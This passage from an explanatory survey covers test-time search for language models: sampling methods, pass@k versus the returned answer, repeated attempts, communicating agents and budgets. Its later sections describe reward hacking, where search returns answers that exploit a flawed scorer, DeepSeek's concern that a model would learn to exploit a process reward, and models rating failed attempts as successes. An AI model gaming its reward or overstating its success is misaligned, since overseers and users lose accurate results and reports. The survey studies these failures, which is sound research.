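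Suppose the twist function swaps two values, giving "road" 0.20 and "coast" 0.01. The first round of resampling leaves about 952 particles with "road", 14 with "coast" and 34 with "ridge". If the model draws the last word freely, about 10 of the "road" particles, 3 of the "coast" particles and 2 of the "ridge" particles end on "lighthouse". The final weights divide by the old estimates, so each "road" sentence has weight 5, each "coast" sentence 100 and each "ridge" sentence 20. With the unrounded counts, "coast" gets 76.9% of the total weight, which is the right share. But that share depends on about three sentences, and an unlucky run may produce none. A beam search with the same bad estimates would not make this correction.

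Zhao and colleagues also use the twist function to propose tokens, drawing each one in proportion to p(w | s) × ψ(s + w). This is the conditioning rule with an estimate in place of R. If the estimate is exact, every particle has the same weight and resampling is unnecessary. Proposing tokens this way requires a value of ψ for every token in the vocabulary, so they design the twist function to compute all the values together.

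### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The left-to-right procedures commit to the beginning of a text before they see its end. Markov chain Monte Carlo can go back and change the beginning. *Reasoning with Sampling*, the 2025 paper by Karan and Du, uses a classic version called Metropolis–Hastings:

1. Write a text x.
2. Choose a random position in x and keep everything before it.
3. Generate a new ending, which gives a proposed text x′.
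4. Replace x with x′ with the acceptance probability below. Otherwise, keep x.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds and return the current text.

```
acceptance = min(1, [target(x′) × q(x | x′)] / [target(x) × q(x′ | x)])
```

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The formula uses the two target weights only as a ratio, so the program never has to add up the weights of all possible texts. If the program runs for long enough, its output is a sample from the target distribution.

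Suppose the program rewrites the first word of the lighthouse sentence using the model's own probabilities, and the target weight is p times the reach probability. The p's cancel in the acceptance ratio, leaving the ratio of the reach probabilities. The program always accepts a change from "road" to "coast", but accepts the reverse with probability 0.01/0.20, or 5%. In the long run, the first word is "coast" 76.9% of the time and "road" 13.5%. Changes between the two words are then equally frequent in each direction, because 0.769 × 0.7 × 0.05 and 0.135 × 0.2 are both about 0.027.

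Karan and Du aim to sample from the power distribution described in the discussion of scores, with α = 4. This method needs no separate scorer. To avoid starting from a poor long text, the program adds a block of up to 192 tokens at a time, and after each block it runs ten rounds of rewriting on everything written so far. The number of generated tokens grows roughly with the square of the length. For an average answer of 679 tokens, they put the total at 8.84 times that of ordinary generation, but their formula is an approximation for long texts. Adding up the tokens for each of the four blocks gives about 13.5 times.

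If a 600-token proof commits to one of two strategies at token 20, resampling from a uniformly random position starts early enough to change that choice only about 3% of the time. The other rounds only rewrite the details. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), therefore favour positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, and adjust the acceptance probability to keep the target distribution the same.

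A test of whether these jumps mark real decisions compared solutions rewritten from the positions with the largest and smallest jumps. Among 16 rewrites from the same position, the number of different final answers was 63% of the number of rewrites for large jumps and 47% for small ones. Answers varied more after large jumps, as expected, but they also varied a lot after small ones. The proof that the method needs far fewer rounds assumes a much cleaner pattern, in which jumps occur only at decision points.

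The sampler in *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) skips blocks of text in which the model is nearly certain. The paper describes the sampler as approximate.

Zhou and colleagues also compared several procedures with the same target. On MATH-500, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, sequential Monte Carlo scored 69.8%, a version with look-ahead estimates 70.4%, rewriting from random positions 67.4% and rewriting from uncertain positions 71.9%. Sampling at a low temperature scored 62.3%, and ordinary sampling 35.9%. Most of the gain over ordinary sampling came from sharpening the distribution, and the choice among the four procedures mattered much less. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own versions of the two sequential methods because no public code existed, so the small differences are weak evidence for their own method.

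### The size of a step

Most of these procedures use tokens, sentences or whole answers as their steps. With tokens, the program can list every option, but the tree gets very deep. Feng and colleagues used trees up to 64 tokens deep for one task, with 50 options at each step. With sentences, the tree is much shallower, but the program can sample only a few of the many possible sentences at each step, so it may miss good ones.

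If each sample has a 5% chance of being the right step, six samples miss it 74% of the time, 20 miss it 36% of the time and 50 miss it 8% of the time. Feng and colleagues measured the effect of the number of samples, or width, on Game of 24, where the task is to make 24 from four given numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They used beam search with a value function and kept only one path.

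| Task | Options per step | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 6 | 43.2% | 206 |
| Game of 24 | 20 | 64.8% | 370 |
| Game of 24 | 50 | 74.6% | 528 |
| GSM8K | 3 | 49.1% | 260 |
| GSM8K | 6 | 52.5% | 485 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 52.2% | 778 |

In Game of 24, a wrong first calculation can make the target impossible to reach, so considering many first steps is useful. For the word problems, considering more than six options used more tokens without improving the results.

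When the candidates are whole answers, each new one can be an independent draw, as in best-of-N, or a revision of an earlier answer. Wei and colleagues describe versions of Monte Carlo tree search that use revisions. The tree in these versions contains only complete solutions, and each move down a branch rewrites one. Any scorer for finished texts will work, but a rewrite takes far more tokens than adding one step to a partial answer.

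### Keeping the alternatives different

Having several candidates helps little if they all express the same idea. The simplest remedy is to delete duplicates, as Feng and colleagues do after each expansion. This removes only exact repeats, so differently worded versions of the same bad idea can still fill a beam.

Sequential Monte Carlo deliberately duplicates texts when it resamples. Repeated resampling can leave every text in the group with the same opening, even if the endings differ. Programs can limit this by resampling only when the weights become too uneven. A common measure of how even the weights are is the effective sample size, which is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. In the lighthouse example it is 325, so the 1,000 weighted particles are equivalent to about 325 equally weighted ones.

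A fixed tree also limits variety. Feng and colleagues drew ten answers from a tree with three options per step and combined them using an outcome reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K was 52.4%, compared with 56.4% for ten answers drawn freely.

Markov chain Monte Carlo can get stuck on one approach if every path to a better one goes through less probable texts. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs two chains to address this. One has a flatter target distribution and changes its text more freely, while the other strongly favours probable texts. Occasionally the program proposes to swap their texts, so the second chain can jump to an approach that the first one found.

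Evidence on whether rewriting preserves variety is mixed. Karan and Du found that, with many attempts per problem on MATH-500, power sampling solved as many problems as ordinary sampling. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested a version that rewrites only at selected positions on 120 AIME problems. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 24.2% of them at least once, compared with 30.0% for ordinary sampling. Single-attempt accuracy was about 10% for both. The studies used different models, problems and versions of the method, so a designer can't assume that rewriting will preserve variety.

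### Spending a fixed budget

Pendurkar and Sharon's experiments show how a procedure's shape determines what a budget buys. They count each generated thought as one query, or two if the model also has to rate it. Every extension generates up to three thoughts, and the beam has a width of three. By these rules, a budget of 30 queries goes as follows:

| Procedure | Cost of going one level deeper | What 30 queries buy |
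|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 6 at the first level, then 18 | Two full levels, with 6 queries left over |
| Guided depth-first search | 6 | Five levels along one path |
| Levin tree search | 3 | Ten extensions anywhere in the tree |

Levin tree search can use all ten extensions on one path if it is much more probable than the others, or divide them among several paths that are about equally probable. The temperature used to compute the cost adjusts this balance. At a very low temperature, the search behaves much like depth-first search. A very high temperature makes all options look equally probable, so the search explores level by level.

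On block-stacking puzzles that take four moves, depth-first search was slightly ahead at a budget of 15 queries, since going straight down one path reaches an answer sooner. Levin tree search did better at most other budgets. Counting a rating as a full query favours Levin tree search, because a yes-or-no rating takes much less computation than writing a thought, but the results were similar when Pendurkar and Sharon measured time instead.

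The sorting task removes the difference in counting because both searches used only the model's probabilities. Levin tree search led by zero to five percentage points across four models. With only 100 problems, gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

Counting queries or tokens can still hide most of the computation when the scorer is a different size from the generator. Wei and colleagues propose reporting the parts separately, and give a rough total:

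```
compute ≈ 2 × generator parameters × tokens generated
        + 2 × scorer parameters × tokens read
        + computation for tests or proof checks
```

One suggestion is to spend 20–30% of total compute on scoring. *A\*-Decoding* used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, in some tests with a generator of only 1 billion parameters. With that pairing, generating a 400-token solution takes about 0.8 trillion operations and scoring it once takes 5.6 trillion, or 88% of the total. If the reward model rereads all the text so far after each of ten steps, scoring takes about 31 trillion operations.

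Chatziveroglou reports that the method generates up to three times fewer tokens than the alternatives, but makes only up to 30% fewer calls to the reward model. With these model sizes, and assuming that each call processes the same amount of text, total computation would fall by about 35%.

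## What search has added on problems with checkable answers

Two numbers measure how well search works: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and the accuracy of the one answer the program returns. Pass@k is never lower than this accuracy, and it describes what a user gets only if the program can recognise a right answer.

### Pass@k and the returned answer

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw more attempts than they need. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, draw N attempts per problem, count the C correct ones, and work out how often a random group of k attempts would include one of them:

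```
pass@k = average over problems of  1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)
```

With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@1 is 20%. Pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%, because 56 of the 120 possible groups of three attempts contain only wrong ones.

With repeated attempts at a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks quickly. The share of a benchmark solved at least once rises much more slowly, because the problems that remain unsolved are the hard ones. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in half of the benchmark on any one attempt, and a 0.3% chance for each problem in the other half. Pass@1 is then about 15%, pass@10 is 50%, pass@100 is 63% and pass@1,000 is 98%.

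Choosing among the attempts at random gives an accuracy of pass@1, and choosing perfectly gives pass@k. The gap between the two is the most a selector can gain over random choice. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measures a selector by the share of this gap it recovers. In the study, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks, such as repairing a code repository. Three models then scored the same attempts, and a program returned the attempt with the highest score.

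| Selector | Accuracy of the returned attempt | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (pass@1) | 42.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 28% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 31% |
| GLM-5.2, a much stronger model | 64.6% | 53% |
| Perfect choice (pass@32) | 85.0% | 100% |

On one task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one attempt out of 32 and rated 31 of them as successes.

The distinction can change which of two models scores higher. Tmax-9B's pass@32 was 84.0%, above the 72.8% that GLM-5.2 reached with a single attempt. But in further tests on attempts by Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2, the small models never recovered more than 47% of the gap. At that rate Tmax-9B would return a correct attempt at most 69% of the time, so it wouldn't overtake GLM-5.2 without outside help.

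### The Game of 24

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration, tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games of the Game of 24. GPT-4 wrote one calculation at a time. After each calculation, it rated three times whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the five best candidates at each of the three steps.

| Method | Games solved |
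|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, one attempt | 4.0% |
| Majority vote over 100 attempts | 9.0% |
| At least one of 100 attempts right | 49% |
| Tree search keeping one candidate | 45% |
| Tree search keeping five candidates | 74% |

The comparison between 4% and 74% is uneven because the search used far more computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 70 partial solutions per game and four model calls for each, or around 280 calls in total. The 49% from 100 attempts is a fairer baseline, since a few lines of code can check whether an equation makes 24. Those attempts took fewer calls than the tree search, although each call produced a whole solution instead of a single step.

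The tree search still did better, and the errors suggest this is because it can drop a bad start. About 60% of the ordinary attempts had already gone wrong after the first calculation, and they spent most of their tokens after that mistake.

Few problems suit search this well, however. There are at most 3,888 sequences of calculations on four numbers, so an ordinary program could try them all without a language model. The steps are also obvious, and a partial solution is easy to judge. Results from such a game are weak evidence about tasks where nobody knows what the steps should be.

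### Thousands of independent attempts

Brown and colleagues tested the simplest search, scoring attempts only after they were finished. They drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the share of problems solved by Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Brown and colleagues found that such curves often follow

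```
pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)
```

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Putting the curve through the two SWE-bench figures gives a = −1.84 and b = −0.21, and predicts 27% for five attempts. The measured figure was 29.6%. The formula fitted less well elsewhere, most visibly on formal proofs.

The 56% depends on the benchmark's tests, which determine whether any of the 250 attempts succeeded. A developer with a new bug report usually doesn't have tests that confirm the fix, and would have to write them or choose among the attempts some other way.

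Results on mathematics problems show how much is lost without a checker. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B's coverage (pass@k) rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing among the answers by majority vote, with a reward model, and by votes weighted by the reward model. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. For most of the problems the model could solve, the program had a right answer but returned a wrong one.

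Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the right answer to school math problems, and over 90% used valid reasoning. This suggests that few of the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, which no selector could reliably pick out, so a better selector could find more of them.

### Small models with more attempts

If a small model needs much less computation per attempt, it can make several attempts for the price of one by a large model. In the SWE-bench experiment, five attempts per problem by DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of the problems for a total of $10.80. One attempt per problem by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for a total of $51. The five-attempt figure is again pass@k, so the $10.80 doesn't include choosing among the attempts.

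The model size that makes better use of a fixed compute budget depends on the task. Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal computation. The smaller model had higher coverage on school math, MATH and formal proofs, while the larger one almost always had higher coverage on competitive programming.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that the best way to use the computation also depends on how hard the question is. Choosing a method to suit each question made the search more than four times as efficient as best-of-N. With the same total computation, a small model with search could beat a model 14 times its size, but only on questions where the small model already had some success.

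*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a larger reversal, in which a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search did better on MATH-500 than a 405-billion-parameter model. The best search depended on the generator, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem, so a designer can't simply copy the winning settings to another model or a harder set of problems.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, October 2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter coding model given eight attempts with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family given one. It measures time and energy as well as accuracy. The smaller model also had some visible tests, and a program returned the most probable attempt among those that passed. That attempt was then graded on separate hidden tests.

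| Benchmark | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt | Speed advantage of the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 times |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9 times |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3 times |

The smaller model also needed about a quarter of the memory. Eight attempts don't take eight times as long because of how the hardware works. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and for a single text this takes much longer than the arithmetic. The chip can use the same reading for several texts at once. In a simple model of this process, the time per token is

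```
time = larger of (weight bytes / memory speed)  and  (2 × parameters × texts / arithmetic speed)
```

On an Nvidia H100 with 16-bit weights, the two are equal at about 295 texts. Real systems have other delays. In the measurements, which used a newer chip, eight attempts on MBPP+ took 1.73 times as long as one.

The comparison doesn't show that the larger model is redundant. The 32B model had no tests for choosing an answer. A 14B model with eight attempts scored higher than the 7B on all four benchmarks, but it was no faster than the 32B on HumanEval+ and slower on BigCodeBench. The result matters most to someone whose computer has enough memory for the small model but not the large one.

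### Searching over ideas

Ordinary repeated sampling often produces the same wrong program with small changes. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, address this with PlanSearch, which varies the idea before the model writes any code:

1. Ask the model for three to six observations about the problem, such as "use binary search".
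2. Form every combination of up to two observations, including the empty one.
3. For each combination, ask for further observations that build on it, and combine those in the same way.
4. Ask for a solution in plain language from each final combination, then for another on the assumption that the first is wrong.
5. Have the model turn each solution into pseudocode, and then into a program.

With four observations each time, the first two steps give 11 combinations, the third raises that to 121, and the fourth produces 242 ideas. The observations are meant to make the attempts different, and many of them may be false.

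The results on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, were as follows.

| Model | One attempt | Pass@200, ordinary sampling | Pass@200, PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |

The four models are within three points of each other with one attempt, but 12 points apart with PlanSearch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gains the most, which was not predictable from the single-attempt ranking. Ordinary sampling accounts for 15 points of its improvement, and the variety of ideas for another 21. Each PlanSearch program takes several model calls, so generating 200 takes more compute than 200 ordinary attempts. The 77.0% figure is the chance that at least one of the 200 programs is correct.

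### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

By early 2025, there was evidence that elaborate search might be unnecessary. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two approaches that its developers abandoned, one of which was a process reward model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists the reasons: steps in general reasoning were hard to define, their correctness was hard to judge, and the model being trained would learn to exploit the reward.

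DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search. It had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags, searched over those steps with a value model, and trained both models on the results. The developers hoped that repeating this would improve both models together, as it had in AlphaZero. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the value model, which guides every step, was hard to train. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards instead.

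*DeepSeek-R1* reports failing to train a model to keep improving through its own search, but accepts that tree search can improve answers when it starts with a good value model. The training failure isn't general, since *DeepSearch* (2025) later reported gains from tree search during the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its program looks across the whole tree for promising places to continue. It also trains on the model's most confident wrong solution, which raised average scores by 0.86 points compared with using a wrong solution chosen at random.

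### When a newer model overtakes a search system

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them, and has two guesses at applying it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that led the benchmark's verified ranking in February 2026. The system generates up to 29 candidate grids with several commercial models, which work from text, from images or by writing code. Each of three judge calls then compares the reasoning behind all the candidates and ranks its top two. A first choice earns two points, a second choice earns one, and the two grids with the most points become the guesses.

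The system scored 72.9%, compared with 54.2% for the best single model, and cost $38.99 per puzzle. The judges accounted for 13% of that cost, and using them instead of a majority vote solved seven more puzzles on the public set. Land argues that the right answer to a hard puzzle is often one that only a minority of attempts reach, because a puzzle that most attempts get right isn't hard for that model.

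In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly scored 92.5% on the same benchmark. Land's system used older models, so the two results differ in both model and search, and comparing them can't show whether a better model makes search obsolete. The score also doesn't show what the provider's software does between receiving a question and returning an answer. Testing whether search still helps would require running the same model with and without it.

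Something closer to that test exists for ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark of small games without instructions. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the 25 public games in the benchmark organisers' evaluation and 85.1% inside the paper's outer loop. The score rewards finishing levels in few actions. The loop gives the model a memory and has it predict the result of each batch of moves, so each batch also tests a prediction.

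It runs a single agent on each game, though, and doesn't select among parallel attempts, so the gain is evidence for outer loops in general. Groups of agents provide more useful evidence for search in particular.

### Attempts that share their discoveries

Independent attempts waste information because each agent has to find out for itself what others have already learned, such as what a button does. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, let identical agents work on the same task with a shared log and no leader or fixed roles. Each agent first claims an approach that differs from the others, then posts its results and failures with evidence. It may adopt another agent's approach only when that approach gives clearly better results.

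Park and colleagues tested this on the same 25 games with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on the benchmark, but a weaker model leaves more room to measure a difference.

| Number of agents | Games solved, independent | Games solved, communicating | Independent agents needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

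So three communicating agents did as well as about four times as many independent ones, and five did as well as 33, nearly seven times as many. These multiples are based on very few successes. The published rates imply that only eight of the 1,600 independent runs finished a game, six of them on the same game. The five-agent team's 8.0% average comes entirely from four games. On one, the team succeeded 65% of the time, while none of 64 independent runs did. The 33 independent agents match the team's average by solving the other three games more often, and would still fail on that one.

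Part of the teams' advantage comes from generating more tokens, nearly twice as many as the same number of independent agents. But the larger groups of independent agents needed to match the teams would use 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams did. Below about 400,000 tokens per agent, independent agents did better, because the team members hadn't yet found enough to make communicating worthwhile.

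In one open-ended packing problem, teams of three agents shared ideas while writing programs to fit irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. On one team, an agent suggested placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its own program was too slow to benefit. A second agent read the suggestion, wrote a faster version and took the lead. A third extended the rule to count contact with the rectangle's sides. The team finished with a score of 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 agents working alone and 0.894 for the previous record. There were 20 teams, so both sides had 60 agents, and both had the same time limit.

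In all of these tasks, the agents could measure their progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the feedback may not rank unfinished solutions reliably, two communicating agents did better than a single attempt but no better than two independent attempts. An agent that can't tell whether another agent's idea is better may give up a good approach for a bad one.

### Parallel attempts in products

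A commercial provider that generates twenty answers to show the user one has to consider token use and waiting time as well as accuracy. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with a majority vote over parallel attempts on MATH-500. Longer reasoning was more accurate for a given number of tokens, but the parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because they run at the same time.

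The case for parallel attempts also depends on how many users share the hardware. Galanti and colleagues point out that a data centre already fills its chips with requests from many users, so an extra attempt for one of them takes capacity from the others. A laptop with a single user has most of its arithmetic capacity idle. Parallel attempts are therefore easier to justify on a personal device, even though the data centre has far more computing power.

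A provider can also reduce the cost by stopping early. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (2026) introduces AutoTTS, in which the coding agent Claude Code designs the rules for starting and stopping attempts. The developers first generate and store many solutions. The agent then writes a controller, tests it on the stored solutions, reads the logs and tries again, without new calls to the model that wrote the solutions. The whole process cost $39.87 and took 160 minutes.

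The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* describes the resulting controller, which tracks how confidence in the leading answer changes. It starts more attempts when confidence hardly moves and no new ones when confidence rises quickly. It gives more computation to attempts that agree with the current majority and drops the others only after they have diverged for several rounds. At a low-compute setting, it used about 70% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 64 complete answers, with about the same accuracy. The method that produced the controller can't yet design tree searches.

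A simpler plan would be to ask the model beforehand how likely it is to succeed and save the extra attempts for hard tasks. Suvarna and colleagues found that models overestimate their chances too much for this to work. On the 100 command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points and GLM-5.2 by 13.

### When extra attempts pay

More attempts don't help if the model can't produce a right answer. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 attempts per problem from eight older models, the Pythia family, on competitive programming, and none was correct. A single-attempt score isn't enough to tell whether a model is incapable or unreliable. On BigCodeBench, Galanti and colleagues' 7B model was 8.7 points behind the 32B model with one attempt, but only 1.4 points behind when a problem counted as solved if any of 50 attempts was correct. On LiveCodeBench it was still 5.7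 points behind, so some problems were probably too hard for it.

Compressing a model mainly makes it less reliable. Galanti and colleagues tested a version of a 27-billion-parameter model with its weights reduced to one bit each. Its single-attempt accuracy was 2.2 to 8.3 points lower than the original's, but the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts differed by no more than 1.5 points. Making two to four attempts and testing each one was enough to make up the loss in single-attempt accuracy. Four attempts by the compressed model took longer than one by the original on one Apple laptop chip, but were about 1.6 times faster on a newer one.

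The program also has to recognise the right answer. To find out where this fails, Galanti and colleagues took away the visible tests, had the model write its own, and drew 500 attempts per problem. They separate three kinds of failure:

- None of the attempts is correct. This happened on 57% of the LiveCodeBench problems.
- A correct program and a wrong one get the same results on every test, so no rule based on those results can tell them apart. This cost between 5.4 and 18.6 points, depending on the benchmark.
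- The results do separate them, but the program's rule for combining the results picks the wrong one. This cost between 4.3 and 7.7 points.

Each failure needs a different remedy. More attempts can help only with the first failure, and a better voting rule can help only with the third. On BigCodeBench, where the second was the main problem, a compressed 7B model with 50 attempts scored 53.5% using its own tests and 67.9% using the benchmark's visible tests. On a fixed budget, improving the tests there would help more than generating another 50 programs.

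Finally, the attempts have to differ in the part that determines whether they succeed. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five ideas for each of 75 programming problems, then 25 programs for each idea. The success rate for an idea was usually close to 0% or 100%. Suppose one idea in five always leads to a working program and the others never do. The chance that at least one of five programs works is then 20% if they all come from the same idea, and 67% if each comes from an independent idea.

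Training can reduce this variety. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions often did much better on the first attempt than versions without that training, but lost the lead, and sometimes fell behind, when both had many attempts. The search itself can also reduce variety. Land found that detailed instructions on how to reason and repeated rounds of revision made the candidates more alike and lowered the final score.

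## What happens when a search exploits its score

Extra attempts give a search more right answers to choose from, but also more wrong answers that happen to score well. Beyond some number of attempts, the score of the returned text can keep rising while its quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

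### How overrated texts reach the top

A text's score amounts to its true quality plus an error, so a text can rank first because it is good, because the scorer overrates it, or both. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

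Drawing more candidates can still improve the returned text, even though the winner's curse makes that text worse than its score suggests. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 candidates then scores 3.5 on average, and the best of 10,000 scores 5.4. In both cases, half of the average score is quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that with errors of this kind, expected quality always rises with the score.

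Extra candidates make the result worse only if, near the top of the scale, texts with higher scores are worse on average. This can happen when the scoring errors on a few texts are much larger than the real differences in quality. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers that were better when they were longer. It may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps.

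Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time. The scorer gives right answers 0.9 and wrong answers 0.1, except that one answer in 1,000 is wrong but gets 1.0 because the scorer misses the error. Best-of-N returns a right answer only if the N candidates include at least one right answer and none of these flawed ones, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.899^N.

| Candidates (N) | Returned answer is right |
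|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 64.5% |
| 44 | 94.8% |
| 200 | 81.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The average score of the returned answer rises all the way down the table.

### A verifier that accepts some wrong answers

A verifier that only accepts or rejects fails differently, because more attempts don't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose one answer in 100 is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts all 100 right ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts increase both counts in proportion.

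If the program returns a random accepted answer, or nothing when the verifier rejects them all, a formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives its exact chance of success:

```
P(returned answer is right) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

Here a is the probability that an answer is right and the verifier accepts it (0.01), and s is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, whether right or wrong (0.0199).

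| Attempts | At least one is right | Returned answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50.3% |

With few attempts, the verifier does almost as well as a perfect one. The ceiling of a/s matters only after many attempts, and it depends on the question as well as the verifier. If only one answer in 1,000 to a question is right, the same verifier's accepted answers are right 9% of the time. For a graded score, Iyengar shows that the ceiling is the share of right answers among the texts with the highest scores. In the example of flawed answers above, that share is zero.

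Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on code. They drew at least 200 programs per task on one benchmark and 50 on another, used the benchmarks' original unit tests as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed. Weaker models had a higher share of programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. This result rules out catching up only when the stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is above the weaker model's ceiling, so it is consistent with the successes of small models described earlier, some of which also used hidden tests.

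In an experiment that also counted the harm from wrong answers, a correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost between zero and eight points, and returning nothing scored zero. Even with free computation, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, and for weak models with a high penalty it could be zero. Easy tasks tend to produce a passing program early, so later attempts mostly affect hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. With a penalty of one point, an accepted answer averages about zero points in the one-in-100 example and −0.82 in the one-in-1,000 example.

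### How far best-of-N moves from the model

Many studies of over-optimisation measure the strength of a search by how far it moves the output away from the model's own distribution. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

```
D(q ‖ p) = sum over all texts y of  q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))
```

The model gives text y the probability p(y), and the search returns it with probability q(y). The divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the texts the search returns. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

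For best-of-N, the divergence is at most

```
ln N − (N − 1)/N
```

which is 3.91 − 0.98 = 2.93 nats for N = 50. Several earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound.

The lighthouse example shows the gap. If the score is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, best-of-50 raises the chance of a lighthouse sentence from 5.2% to 93.1%. Random tie-breaking leaves the proportions within each group unchanged, so the sum needs only two terms:

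```
0.931 × ln(0.931 / 0.052) + 0.069 × ln(0.069 / 0.948) ≈ 2.50
```

At N = 1,000, the bound is 5.91 nats, but the actual value is 2.96 and can't go higher, because once the candidates include a lighthouse sentence, further draws can't raise the best score. The bound is nearly exact when ties are rare and each individual text is very improbable, which is typical of long answers with graded scores.

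The divergence measures only how far the search has moved, and the direction matters more. In the example with the flawed answers, returning only right answers in their original proportions would give a divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. Best-of-10,000 has a divergence of 6.9 nats and returns a flawed answer almost every time.

### Experiments on over-optimisation

Measuring true quality usually requires many human judgements. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model generated the candidate answers. Best-of-N selected the one that a smaller reward model scored highest, and the 6-billion-parameter model then measured its quality.

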